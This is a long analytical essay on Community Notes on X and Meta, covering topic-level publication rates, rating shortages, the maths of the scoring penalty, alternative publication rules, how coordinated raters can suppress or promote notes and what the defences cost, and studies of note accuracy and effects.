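Raters agree more easily about scams than about elections. The table shows how often X had published notes on each of ten topics by June 2026, according to Andreou and Sirivianos. The last column gives the notes' average distance from the middle of the political axis.

| Topic | Notes published | Political distance |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
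| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

X published 10.9% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by topic using mostly English keywords, which matched only about a fifth of the notes, so the topic figures are approximate. Political distance explains much of the order of the topics, but not all. Notes about Israel and Gaza were less politically divided than notes about guns, yet X published them about half as often. Ratings of the Israel and Gaza notes also varied widely along the second axis.

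Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern around four national elections. In the weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, X published 6.9% of notes about the election and 14.7% of notes overall. Britain, France and Germany had smaller gaps in the same direction. Raters had judged few of the unpublished notes Not Helpful. In the full data up to March 2025, they had reached that verdict on only 2.8% of notes that called a post misleading.

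Low publication rates don't prove that X is withholding good notes, since contested subjects may also attract worse ones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024), a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election and found that 209 of them (74%) did not show users an accurate note, as StratNews Global reports in *Community Notes On X.Com "Failing To Counter False" Claims On US Polls*. CCDH blames the requirement for consensus. The 74% applies only to posts that CCDH had judged misleading, not to political posts in general, but it does show that many false claims went uncorrected.

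A post may lack a note for reasons other than disagreement among raters. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a post that cited more than 2.6 million reported vaccine injuries without explaining that such reports don't show that a vaccine caused the harm. The post got over 25,000 views in a day, and nobody had proposed a note. A reader who sees no note can't tell whether raters disagreed, too few responded, or no one wrote a note.

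It is often sensible to leave a note unpublished. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, usually fewer than 20% of the unpublished notes were helpful, but the unpublished notes still included over 40% of all the helpful ones. Caution also protects the programme's reputation. In *The trust consensus paradox*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, finds that Community Notes appears to be trusted across the political spectrum, and that the features behind this trust also make it less effective on polarizing content.

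But withholding a note protects readers only from a bad note. The misleading post stays up, and readers may find it more believable because it has no note. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in which attaching warnings to some false headlines led people to consider the headlines without warnings more accurate. If readers treat Community Notes the same way, publishing notes on scams but not on elections could lead them to think that false claims about elections have been checked.

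The harm done by reaching no verdict therefore depends on the claim. If people disagree about which context matters, or if the evidence is still incomplete, no verdict is a reasonable result. In the Los Angeles case, published vote totals could settle the question, so the lack of a verdict was a failure. The status Needs More Ratings covers both situations, and the model can't distinguish them because its only input is ratings.

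X could resolve more polarizing content by loosening its penalties or its limit on the note factor, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out, but it would also publish more slanted notes. Citing better evidence may avoid some of this trade-off. In the United States, X published 21.3% of notes that cited professional fact-checkers, well above the average, and an even higher share when the writer was on the right. These notes may differ in other ways, such as addressing claims that are easier to check, but the result suggests that professional fact-checks can win agreement across the political divide.

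## Reaching verdicts when ratings are few

A note that both sides would approve can still go unpublished because too few people rate it. According to Laprevotte, X published 10.7% (91,670 of 857,256) of the notes that contributors wrote between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026. Most of the others never got a verdict.

Published notes also tend to arrive late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note. On average, a post gets half of its reposts within 6.25 hours.

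### Where the time and the ratings go

Much of the delay comes before anyone can rate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found a median of 10.4 hours between a misleading post and its first note. A verdict took another 7.2 hours, and 87.9% of the notes never got one. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) looked at notes in general and found that successful ones reached Helpful status a median of 6.2 hours after submission. The mean was 21.7 hours because some notes took far longer. Notes submitted long after the post took longer to succeed and succeeded less often, probably because fewer people were still seeing the post.

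Arora and colleagues report that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, partly because AI writers had joined. The number of ratings stayed roughly the same, so ratings per note fell by 35%.

The average number of ratings per note is still fairly high. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, counted 3.13 million notes and 235 million ratings in X's data release of 1 October 2026. Notes from 2026 that called a post misleading averaged about 50 ratings each, which would be enough for many of them to reach a verdict. But more than half of the notes awaiting a verdict in June had fewer than ten, so the ratings must be heavily concentrated on a minority of notes.

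Some ratings also go to notes arguing that a post is not misleading. X's rules don't allow these notes to become Helpful, so X will not publish them whatever their score. They make up about a fifth of all notes written, and Wack and Warren's figures imply that they received about one in seven of the ratings on notes from 2026.

More ratings would not help a post that has no note. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Only 3.3% had a published note. When Grok reached a clear verdict, it judged about half of the posts true, and those may not have needed a note. Of the posts it judged false, 25.7% had at least one proposed note and 7.0% had a published one. Grok makes mistakes, but if its verdicts are roughly right, most of the false posts had no note for raters to judge.

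A low publication rate may also discourage writers. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford found in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) that the share of notes rated Helpful had broadly declined since May 2024. Laprevotte points out that writers whose first note succeeds are far more likely to write again. Early success may encourage them, or they may already be more committed.

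### Meta's figures

In September 2026, Meta said the more than 1.4 million contributors to its US programme had produced more than 50,000 notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). A year earlier, Meta executive Guy Rosen reported over 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes, 6% of them published, in a post quoted in Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*.

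The number of contributors may have grown less than it seems. Social Media Today reported in September 2025 that Meta had admitted over 250,000 contributors, of whom about 70,000 were active. If the 1.4 million includes everyone admitted, it should be compared with the 250,000, which makes the growth about sixfold rather than twentyfold.

It is also unclear how many of the 50,000 notes readers could see. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, treats all of them as published. But Rosen's earlier figure counted notes written. If the new one does too, a 6% publication rate would mean only about 3,000 published notes. Meta also says that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July, but that figure doesn't measure how many false posts go without one.

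Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* cites a finding by the publication Indicator that only 3% of the Instagram posts debunked by the US bureau of the news agency AFP also had a note. The Oversight Board said in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) that notes could improve discussion on Meta's platforms if they had sufficient scale, speed and protection against manipulation.

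Meta shows its contributors a feed of unresolved notes that favours those on recent and fast-spreading posts. This puts scarce ratings where they matter most, but notes on less popular posts may wait longer.

### How shrinkage creates a volume bar

The intercept penalty shrinks the score of a note with few ratings, by an amount that follows from a short calculation. Suppose a note has k ratings, and r is the average remainder after the software allows for generosity and viewpoint. Without a penalty, the score would be r. With it, the software chooses the score that makes this sum smallest:

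sum of (remainder − score)² + 8.97 × score²

The 8.97 comes from the intercept penalty of 0.15, which the software scales by the average number of ratings per note, about 60. The sum is smallest when k × (r − score) = 8.97 × score, which gives:

score = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Laprevotte describes the penalty as about nine ghost ratings of zero helpfulness that every note starts with. Note B from the earlier example has an r of 0.60. With ten ratings, it scores 0.60 × 10 / 18.97, or 0.32, short of the required 0.40. If later ratings have the same average, the note passes when it has eighteen ratings in total.

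The number of ratings a note needs rises steeply as r approaches 0.40:

| Average remainder (r) | Ratings needed for a score of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |

If raters are as generous as those in the example, a note that they all approve gets an average of 0.80. It would still need nine ratings, close to the effective minimum of about ten that X's team gives.

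The penalty makes sense because chance affects an average more when ratings are few. In a test by Goyal and colleagues, the standard model's predictions were typically off by about 0.29 per rating. With errors of that size, chance alone would typically move the average of five ratings by about 0.13 and the average of 18 by about 0.07. A note with an r of 0.45 after five ratings could therefore easily belong below the bar.

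Requiring a minimum number of ratings leaves many notes at Needs More Ratings, which is in practice a final rejection if no more ratings come. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that met Core's other main conditions and had an r of at least 0.40, but had too few ratings to pass. Among those that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 68.8% none after the third.

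The number of ratings a note needs also depends on how many ratings other notes receive. If the average fell from 60 to 40 ratings per note and X kept the same scaling, the penalty would equal six ghost ratings instead of nine, and note B would pass at 12 ratings. Notes would become easier to publish as ratings became scarcer, even if nobody had decided to accept weaker evidence.

X's own remedy is the Gaussian scorer, which needs fewer ratings and so protects less against chance. The scorer was in use throughout the period when X published 10.7% of notes, so it has not ended the shortage.

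### Giving more weight to informative raters

A platform could also get more information from each rating. Instead of counting every rating equally, as the standard model does, a quality-sensitive version by Goyal and colleagues learns how closely each person's ratings follow the quality of notes:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + s_u·i_n + f_u·f_n

The new number, s_u, is the rater's quality sensitivity. If one note scores 0.5 and another −0.1, then, leaving aside the effect of viewpoint, a rater with a sensitivity of 1 will on average rate the first note 0.6 higher than the second, and a rater with a sensitivity of 0.5 will rate it 0.3 higher. Someone who calls every note helpful has a sensitivity near zero, because their ratings don't change with quality. So does someone who rates notes only by whether they fit their viewpoint, because the model already attributes those ratings to viewpoint.

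The software then relies more on sensitive raters when it scores a note. A rating from someone with a sensitivity of 1.2 carries as much information as 1.44 ordinary ratings, while a rating from someone at 0.5 carries a quarter as much as an ordinary one. A penalty pulls everyone towards 1, so new raters start with normal influence. In practice, most raters stay close to 1, with a median of 1.01 and only one in ten below 0.79.

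Alimohammadi and colleagues instead propose weighting raters by how predictable they are. When Goyal and colleagues tried a version of that approach, it gave the most weight to raters at the political extremes, whose ratings are the easiest to predict. Quality sensitivity had only a slight negative relationship with political extremity.

Sensitivity seems to be a lasting trait, though it takes many ratings to measure. Goyal and colleagues used 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, split each person's ratings in half at random, and estimated sensitivity from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50.

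To test whether the weights reduce the number of ratings a note needs, they took notes from October 2024 that eventually received at least 200 ratings. They scored each note using random samples of its ratings and rater values from before the note appeared, then compared these scores with a later score based on most of the note's ratings. The table shows how many ratings each model needed to get equally close to its later score.

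| Standard model | Quality-sensitive model | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 15 | 27% |
| 40 | about 30 | 26% |
| 80 | about 56 | 30% |
| 160 | about 96 | 40% |

The saving was still 24–27% when both models had a second axis of disagreement, so the weights do more than make up for the missing axis.

But these results come from notes with plenty of ratings and may not carry over to obscure ones. Goyal and colleagues also point out that they compared each model with its own later scores, so a model that quickly settled on a wrong answer would still do well. They therefore ran a simulation in which they knew each note's true quality. The new model reduced the error from 0.194 to 0.143 when 30% of raters ignored quality, but only from 0.107 to 0.101 when none did. The simulated raters behaved as the new model assumes, which probably helped it. The study also doesn't show how many more notes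 X would publish, or how much sooner.

Under this model, raters no longer have equal influence. The model weights raters by comparing them with scores that come from the crowd's own ratings, so an expert who spots an error that most people miss may lose weight. Goyal and colleagues argue that the expert's weight will recover if other raters eventually agree, but they may never do so if the note stops receiving ratings after a day. A rater could also build up influence honestly and then misuse it.

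### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a different way to decide when the evidence is sufficient. The precedent rule, from November 2026, publishes a note if the ratings behind it are at least as strong as those behind several notes that X has already published. It makes four measurements on each side of the main line of disagreement, eight in all:

- Support is the total amount by which favourable ratings exceed what those raters usually give.
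- Opposition is the total amount by which unfavourable ratings fall below what those raters usually give.
- The rating count is the number of people on that side who rated the note.
- The far-rater count is the number of those people who are at least 0.35 from the middle of the axis, where the strongest objections often come from.

A cap limits how much one rating can add to support or opposition. To pass, a note must do at least as well on all eight measures as five published notes did when X approved them, with no less support, no fewer ratings and no more opposition on either side. The note fails if a note with a Not Helpful verdict did at least as well as it did on all eight. Total support must also reach 3.0, equivalent to about eight typical ratings. The note must still pass after the software adds one imaginary, strongly opposing rating to either side.

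Unlike X's rule, the precedent rule compares totals instead of an average. Suppose note B had 20 ratings, twice as many as before, in the same proportions. Its score would be 0.41, and X would publish it. Another note gets the same 20 ratings plus eight "somewhat helpful" ones, four from each side. These eight are mildly favourable, at 0.3 above what the raters usually give, but they lower the average remainder from 0.60 to 0.51 and the score to 0.39. X would not publish this second note, even though it has more support than note B and no more opposition. Under the precedent rule, note B would count in the second note's favour.

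Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying X's public data in order, using notes from before 10 November 2025 as precedents and the 857,256 later notes as the test. The rule published 105,019 of the later notes, including 75.4% of those that X published. It left out 22,596 that X published and added 35,945 that X did not. Adding those 35,945 to the notes X published would raise the share of notes published from 10.7% to 14.9%.

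The gain in speed was usually small. Among notes that both systems published, the rule was faster for 68.7%, and the median gain was 0.9 hours. The mean gain was 9.3 hours because X took a very long time to publish some notes. An hour makes little difference for most posts when the note appears 18 hours late.

Population-sampled ratings give some indication of the added notes' quality. Laprevotte graded each group by the share of these ratings that were "helpful":

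| Group of notes | Grade |
|---|---|
| Added by the rule | 85.8% |
| Published only by X | 86.5% |
| Published by both | 92.0% |
| All published by X | 90.8% |

The added notes are about as good as those that only X published, but this is a low standard. The notes that only X published were unusually contested, with a median of 15.0% "not helpful" ratings, compared with 6.4% for the added notes. The added notes grade five percentage points lower than X's published notes as a whole.

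They still did better than the notes X could gain by relaxing Core. In Laprevotte's approximate reconstruction, lowering the required score from 0.40 to 0.31 added 37,401 notes with a grade of 83.8%, and cutting the intercept penalty from 0.15 to 0.05 added 36,671 with a grade of 81.3%. Checking for support and opposition on each side seems to select better notes than accepting a lower score.

The case for the precedent rule is weaker when it is compared with the Gaussian scorer. When Laprevotte relaxed a reconstruction of that scorer, the notes that only the relaxed scorer added were graded 2.1 percentage points higher than those that only the precedent rule added. Few of the rule's notes had enough population-sampled ratings to be included, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Still, X might get similar results by adjusting a model it already runs.

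The main drawback is that approvals are less stable. Of the added notes that the rule approved before X would have locked their status, 34.1% no longer qualified by then, and those notes had a grade of only 82.6%. X could keep checking and withdraw them, but more notes would then appear and disappear. If X waited until the lock to decide, the rule would add 22,351 notes with a grade of 91.0%, but they would appear two weeks after submission.

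This trade-off depends largely on the imaginary opposing rating. Without it, the rule added 139,019 notes and saved a median of 3.3 hours, but the grade of the added notes fell to 82.7%. With two such ratings, the rule added only 8,588 notes and was typically half an hour slower than X. Requiring more precedents also reduced the number of added notes but changed their grade little.

The replay also can't show how publishing a note would change its later ratings. Once a note appears under a post, many more people see it, including the author's supporters, and some may rate it. The rule would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published, but harder for them to suppress one.

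### Using a published note again

A platform can also need fewer ratings if it attaches a published note to other posts that make the same claim. Professional fact-checking on Meta already works this way. Mündges reports that fact-checking labels covered 49.3 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025, compared with 50,000 US notes, and attributes much of the gap to automatic matching. The comparison exaggerates the difference in effort because it counts labelled posts in one case and notes in the other, but it shows that one investigation can cover many posts.

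X already reuses notes about images and videos when the same media appears in another post. Arora and colleagues tested whether notes could also be reused for claims made in text. They took 340 claims that had received published notes on X in one week of May 2026 and searched for them in 12.8 million posts on Bluesky, another social network. They found 916 matches, covering 140 of the claims. For 47.8% of the matches, the note was already rated Helpful on X when the Bluesky post appeared, so it could have been attached immediately.

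Their automated system compares each new post with the library of notes, picks the three closest, and uses a language model to check whether any of them applies. It found 70.1% of the posts that people had already matched to a note. In a separate test, people judged 72.6% of its matches to be correct, so more than a quarter would have attached a note to the wrong post.

Some errors came from the model filling in missing information. One post said only that "that guy" was sorry because he had been caught. The model attached a note about a particular celebrity's apology, although nothing in the post identified him. In another case, the note corrected a claim about the current temperature, but the new post gave a forecast for the next day. A note can also go out of date when a policy or court case changes.

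When a note is reused on another post, the original raters haven't judged whether it fits there. Even people find this hard to judge. In the test of the system's matches, two annotators initially agreed on only 74.2% of cases. Meta asks contributors whether a note should also appear on identical or nearly identical posts in the same app. That protects against bad matches, but it takes some of the rating time that reuse was meant to save.

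## Resisting dishonest and coordinated raters

A bridging rule is harder for one side to control than a majority vote because extra approval from that side soon stops raising a note's score. Under Birdwatch's old supermajority rule, by contrast, 60 supporters facing 40 opponents could have gotten a note published by recruiting another 150 people from their own side.

Blocking a note is easier than getting one passed, because a note needs support from both sides to pass, while opposition from one side is enough to block it. Note B from the earlier examples just passes, with 20 ratings and a score of 0.41. Two more "not helpful" ratings, from either side, would bring it below the 0.40 threshold. The model has to respond this way because it is designed to detect disagreement and cannot directly distinguish honest objections from dishonest ones.

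Coordinated raters can also create false approval. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found that a few coordinated ratings could lift some weaker notes over the publication threshold. X has since added a safeguard.

### How many dishonest raters it takes

Truong and colleagues added dishonest raters to their simulations of X's main model. In one set of simulations, these raters acted independently and tried to block any note that deserved publication. The rater filter, which removes people whose ratings often differ from the final verdicts, worked well while dishonest raters made up less than about 10% of all raters. At about 12% it failed, because the dishonest raters had shifted the verdicts that the filter compares ratings with. The algorithm then published only unhelpful notes. When the dishonest raters misrated only about 70% of the notes they wanted to block,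 this failure occurred only once they made up more than 20% of all raters.

In another set, the dishonest raters opposed only helpful notes that leaned to one side. The algorithm began to suppress those notes when the group reached about 5% of raters, and suppressed all of them at about 20%. The share of notes it published on the targeted side fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes on the other side were almost unaffected.

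A coordinated group needed between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how honest raters behaved. Smaller groups succeeded when honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate by side. So although polarized raters make slanted notes easier to detect, they also make the system easier to manipulate.

The simulation spread dishonest raters across notes at random, so their share of all raters was roughly their share of each note's ratings. A real group can concentrate on a few notes, so it may need far fewer than 75,000 people, which is 5% of X's 1.5 million raters. Laprevotte reports that the notes X publishes have a median of 57 ratings, and 5–20% of 57 is only three to eleven people. This conversion is rough, because a group that small could not shift verdicts across the whole system and disable the rater filter.

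The simulations also leave out many of X's safeguards. Selvam and colleagues report that X searches for groups of accounts that rate alike, predicts which statuses will flip, and allows extra time to collect ratings on notes that have provisionally qualified. X also uses population-sampled ratings. Truong and colleagues' results therefore show how weak the main model would be on its own, but they don't measure how easily someone could manipulate X today.

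### Documented cases

Small groups have already tried to suppress notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets as not helpful. The tweets came from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. Two of the five accounts were active almost exclusively during the election, and the five sometimes posted identical text. Nobody has established who ran the group.

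An unusually high proportion of the notes the group opposed lost their Helpful status. Indicator concludes that even a small group can be fairly effective, and says this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. How many notes lost their status because of these five accounts is harder to tell, since other Conservative supporters probably disliked the same notes, and about 30% of all published notes later lost their status in the study by Chuai and colleagues. Indicator acknowledges that the group's arguments were not always wrong, so some of the notes may have deserved to lose their status.

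Public appeals can involve far more people. The note about Jacqueline Kennedy lost its Helpful status after a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to vote against it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another called The General. If one in a thousand of the first channel's 160,000 subscribers were contributors who responded, the note would receive 160 extra ratings, nearly three times the median for a published note.

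These subscribers may sincerely believe that a note is wrong, even if they rate it only because someone asked them to. A platform therefore can't define manipulation only as giving a false opinion. The harm comes partly from the loss of independence, because 160 people who follow one appeal provide much less evidence than 160 people who each found and judged the note themselves.

### What the defences cost

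Meta tries to keep fake accounts out before they can rate. According to the Oversight Board, contributors must be over 18 and have an account that is more than six months old and free of the most serious violations. They also need a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta then admits people from a waiting list gradually and at random, which makes it harder for a group to enter together.

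These requirements slow recruitment in a programme that needs more ratings, and they do little against real people who coordinate. They may also deter honest raters in countries where governments punish dissent, because a rating history can reveal someone's politics. Meta says it keeps contributor records separate from user profiles. The Oversight Board did not have enough technical detail to judge whether this protects people.

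A platform can look for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way. But honest people with similar views also do this, and the model uses that similarity to estimate their factors. Suppose that 1,000 of 1.5 million raters are dishonest, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of honest raters. If the platform removed everyone flagged, it would lose 900 dishonest raters and about 15,000 honest ones. A detector that required stronger evidence would flag fewer honest people but miss more coordinated groups, especially small ones.

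Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes on one side. This could reveal an attack without identifying anyone, but the platform would need a way to classify notes by side without relying on the model's own note factors, which become less accurate when dishonest raters are present. A fall could also have an innocent cause, such as a week of weaker notes.

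Openness helps both the people who test these defences and those who want to evade them. X publishes its code and releases ratings after a 48-hour delay. Truong and colleagues used X's algorithm because Meta and TikTok do not provide theirs, and Selvam and colleagues also relied on X's public releases. The delay makes it harder to follow a note's ratings as they arrive, but it also prevents outside researchers from detecting manipulation until most of a post's readers have seen the post.

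Waiting gives honest raters time to outnumber a small group of dishonest ones. X's usual hold before showing a note adds little to the delay of a typical note, which already arrives many hours after the post. The hold matters more for a note that arrives early, because it uses up 8–16% of the time an average post takes to get half of its reposts.

A platform can also require a minimum number of ratings from each side, so that a few accounts can't represent a whole side. Laprevotte found that 2.2% of X's published notes had fewer than three ratings from one of the sides when they qualified. The share was 1.2% among notes added by the precedent rule, which compares the evidence on each side with the evidence for earlier published notes. Without the rule's requirements on rater numbers, that share would have been 46.4%. A minimum delays publication, and a note that interests only one side may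 never reach it, even if the other side would have approved.

Another option is to give less weight to the most active raters. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small minority supplies a disproportionate share of ratings. This concentration grew early in the programme and then levelled off, so it seems to be lasting. The most active contributors are also significantly more polarized than contributors overall, and raters often return to posts by the same authors. A few committed people can therefore have a large effect on the notes on one politician's posts, even if they never coordinate.

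But the most active raters also supply many of the ratings. Note B needs 18 ratings to pass. If half of its ratings came from very active people and counted for half as much, it would need 24. The platform would be discounting ratings, including those from conscientious volunteers, to limit the influence of a minority whose ratings may well be honest.

The quality-sensitive model gives less weight to people whose ratings don't follow the quality of notes, however active they are. In Goyal and colleagues' simulated data, a randomly chosen good rater had a higher sensitivity to quality than a randomly chosen bad one more than 94% of the time. When they added coordinated attacks to real ratings, the scores of targeted notes moved substantially less than under the standard model. They say this protects against naive attacks but doesn't guarantee that raters can never gain by being dishonest.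 They also warn that favouring predictable raters, as Alimohammadi and colleagues propose, would make the system more vulnerable to partisan attacks.

Population-sampled ratings address concentration most directly, because the platform chooses who rates. Five accounts among more than a million have almost no chance of being asked about the note they want to block. If volunteers reject a note that random raters like, the platform has good reason to investigate or collect more ratings before changing the note's status.

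Such a comparison needs enough random ratings to be reliable. If only half of raters find a note helpful, three randomly chosen raters will still all rate it helpful one time in eight. Few unpublished notes have even three such ratings. Collecting more would take time and interrupt more people with requests. Random selection also gives no protection if dishonest raters have joined in large numbers. If they make up 12% of the people X can ask, they will supply about 12% of the answers.

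### Suppression against promotion

Making notes harder to suppress can make them easier to promote. Laprevotte measured this trade-off by simulating coordinated ratings on 10,000 published notes and 10,000 pending ones. The first row of the table shows a reconstruction of Core, X's main model, alone. In the other rows, a note appears if either Core or the precedent rule approves it. The last two rows also require a note to pass the rule after the software subtracts one or two of the strongest possible supporting ratings.

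| System | Published notes one account suppresses | Pending notes five accounts promote | Notes added to X's | Median time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core alone | 24.4% | 4.0% | none | none |
| With the precedent rule | 5.6% | 17.7% | 35,945 | 0.88 hours |
| One supporting rating subtracted | 8.3% | 11.9% | 19,927 | 0.17 hours |
| Two supporting ratings subtracted | 13.3% | 7.0% | 10,141 | −0.37 hours |

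The pattern arises because a note can be published by passing either Core or the precedent rule. To suppress a note, a group must make it fail both, but to promote one, the group needs it to pass only one. Requiring a note to pass both would make promotion harder and suppression easier.

Subtracting supporting ratings reduces promotion but loses most of the precedent rule's intended benefits. With two ratings subtracted, the rule adds fewer than a third as many notes and is typically slower than X. One account can also suppress more than twice as many notes as under the original rule.

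According to Core's own figures, one account can suppress almost a quarter of its published notes, but five accounts can promote only 4% of pending ones. This strong preference for caution fits the decision by Wojcik and colleagues to miss good notes rather than publish bad ones, but it also makes it much easier to protect a misleading post than to publish a misleading note.

Which weakness is worse depends on the notes involved. The promotion figures count any pending note that gets through, including good ones that were waiting for more ratings, so 17.7% is not the share of bad notes that a group could publish. But a false note that passes would appear to have support from both sides, which may lead readers to believe it.

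The choice of rule also matters much less against a larger group. A group of twenty established accounts suppressed 92.6% of notes under Core alone and 91.8% with the precedent rule. It promoted 66.5% under Core alone and 69.3% with the precedent rule. These simulations used an approximate reconstruction of Core without X's other safeguards, and they probably overstate the precedent rule's weakness, because each account had more extreme influence in the simulations than in Core. Still, changing the publication rule alone would not stop a group of twenty. The platform would also have to detect the group, keep it out, or collect enough independent ratings to outweigh it.

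### Where to introduce the system

These risks are greater in countries where governments or political groups already run large networks of accounts. Meta asked the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, which countries to leave out when extending Community Notes beyond the United States. In its opinion of 26 March 2026, the Board recommended that Meta initially leave out countries with a history of large-scale, coordinated disinformation.

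The Oversight Board argues that bridging works only if raters are diverse, independent and acting in good faith. If someone can coordinate enough accounts, apparent agreement becomes weak evidence of accuracy, and the programme could spread the deception it was supposed to correct. The Board expects AI to make networks of coordinated accounts easier to create and run. It also advised against introducing community notes during crises or protracted conflicts, when armed groups might try to legitimise propaganda and some communities may be unable to take part.

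Meta told the Oversight Board that it monitors how contributors behave and had not detected any coordinated manipulation. This is weak reassurance, since Meta would report the same thing if it had missed the manipulation. The Board cited the 5–20% range from the simulations and pointed out that a published note remains open to manipulation for two weeks before Meta locks its status. But the Board had little direct evidence about Meta's system, because Meta had given it only summary figures, in confidence. It based much of its analysis on research about X and warned that the findings might not apply to Meta's system.

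The Oversight Board therefore asked Meta to give researchers data equivalent to what X releases, including the ratings for each note. Meta said it planned to publish such data. The data would let outsiders look for manipulation, but in a repressive country it could also help the authorities work out who had rated a note. The Board wanted Meta to test its privacy protections against simulated attacks before launching in such countries.

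In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta said it would implement in part a recommendation to report every six months on its criteria for choosing countries. It noted the Oversight Board's guidance that the risk of causing harm should weigh more heavily than the risk of failing to prevent it, but said this guidance might not be absolute. It also said it would consider when to delay launches around elections. The response did not include a reporting schedule or the name of any country that Meta would leave out.

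## Checking whether approved notes are accurate

A published note can be wrong even if every rater is honest and independent. Raters say whether a note is helpful, and they may find it helpful because it adds background or expresses a view they share. But someone overseeing an AI system needs to know whether its claims are true.

*Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the 2026 US midterm elections. About a quarter (1,669) concerned US politics. Some refuted claims by politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. But Meta's bridging rule also approved many notes that gave unnecessary context or opinions instead of checking facts.

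Mantzarlis's count also helps interpret Meta's figures. Meta says it publishes about 240 notes a day, which would come to 3,000 in under two weeks. The 50,000 notes it reported in September were therefore probably published, not just proposed.

### What notes do to belief and sharing

The Birdwatch team wanted to select "objectively informative" notes, which Wojcik and colleagues defined as notes that improve readers' understanding of a misleading tweet's main claims. To measure this, they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022, and randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group saw a tweet alone, and the second saw it with a note. Both groups said whether the tweet was accurate and whether they agreed with its main claim. The third group saw the tweet and the note, and said whether the note was helpful.

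In the April survey, which used 46 notes, agreement with the tweet fell by about 26%, and the share who strongly disagreed rose from 29% to 44%. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, although nearly 80% of Democrats called the notes helpful, compared with about half of Republicans.

The notes had no significant effect on whether people called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept a correction but still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. That is plausible, but it means the main result depends on how the survey asked about belief.

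Neither question tests whether the note is true. A persuasive false note would also reduce agreement with a true tweet, and this would count as a success in the survey. The team relied on contributors to identify misleading tweets, and acknowledged that notes "are not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy".

In a later experiment, Twitter randomly showed or hid notes while people used the site normally. People who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it. This figure measures individual decisions, but when someone doesn't share a post, fewer others see it and can share it.

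Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured the total effect of published notes. They tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes between March and June 2023, and X published notes on 6,757 of them. For each post with a published note, they built a comparison from posts whose notes were never published, weighted so that their combined views, likes, replies and reposts matched the post's history before its note appeared. The estimated effect is the gap that opened after the note appeared, which the table shows at 48 hours.

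| Measure | Change in growth after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The totals changed much less because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Notes that appeared within about 12 hours reduced total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours reduced them by 0.1%.

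X did not assign notes at random, so the comparison posts may have differed from the posts with notes in ways their histories didn't show. Two checks make this less worrying. When Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had appeared an hour early, they found no effect during that hour. The results also changed little when they used only comparison posts whose proposed notes had high scores.

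These effects make the accuracy of notes more important. If readers trust false notes as much as true ones, a false note could nearly halve how often an accurate post is shared from then on.

### What experts found in vaccine notes

The best direct evidence on accuracy comes from a study of COVID-19 vaccine notes that Matthew Allen, Nimit Desai and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. It found that 97.5% of the notes were entirely accurate, according to UC San Diego's announcement, *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. In later papers, Miller and colleagues give the figure as 97% and Laprevotte gives it as 98%.

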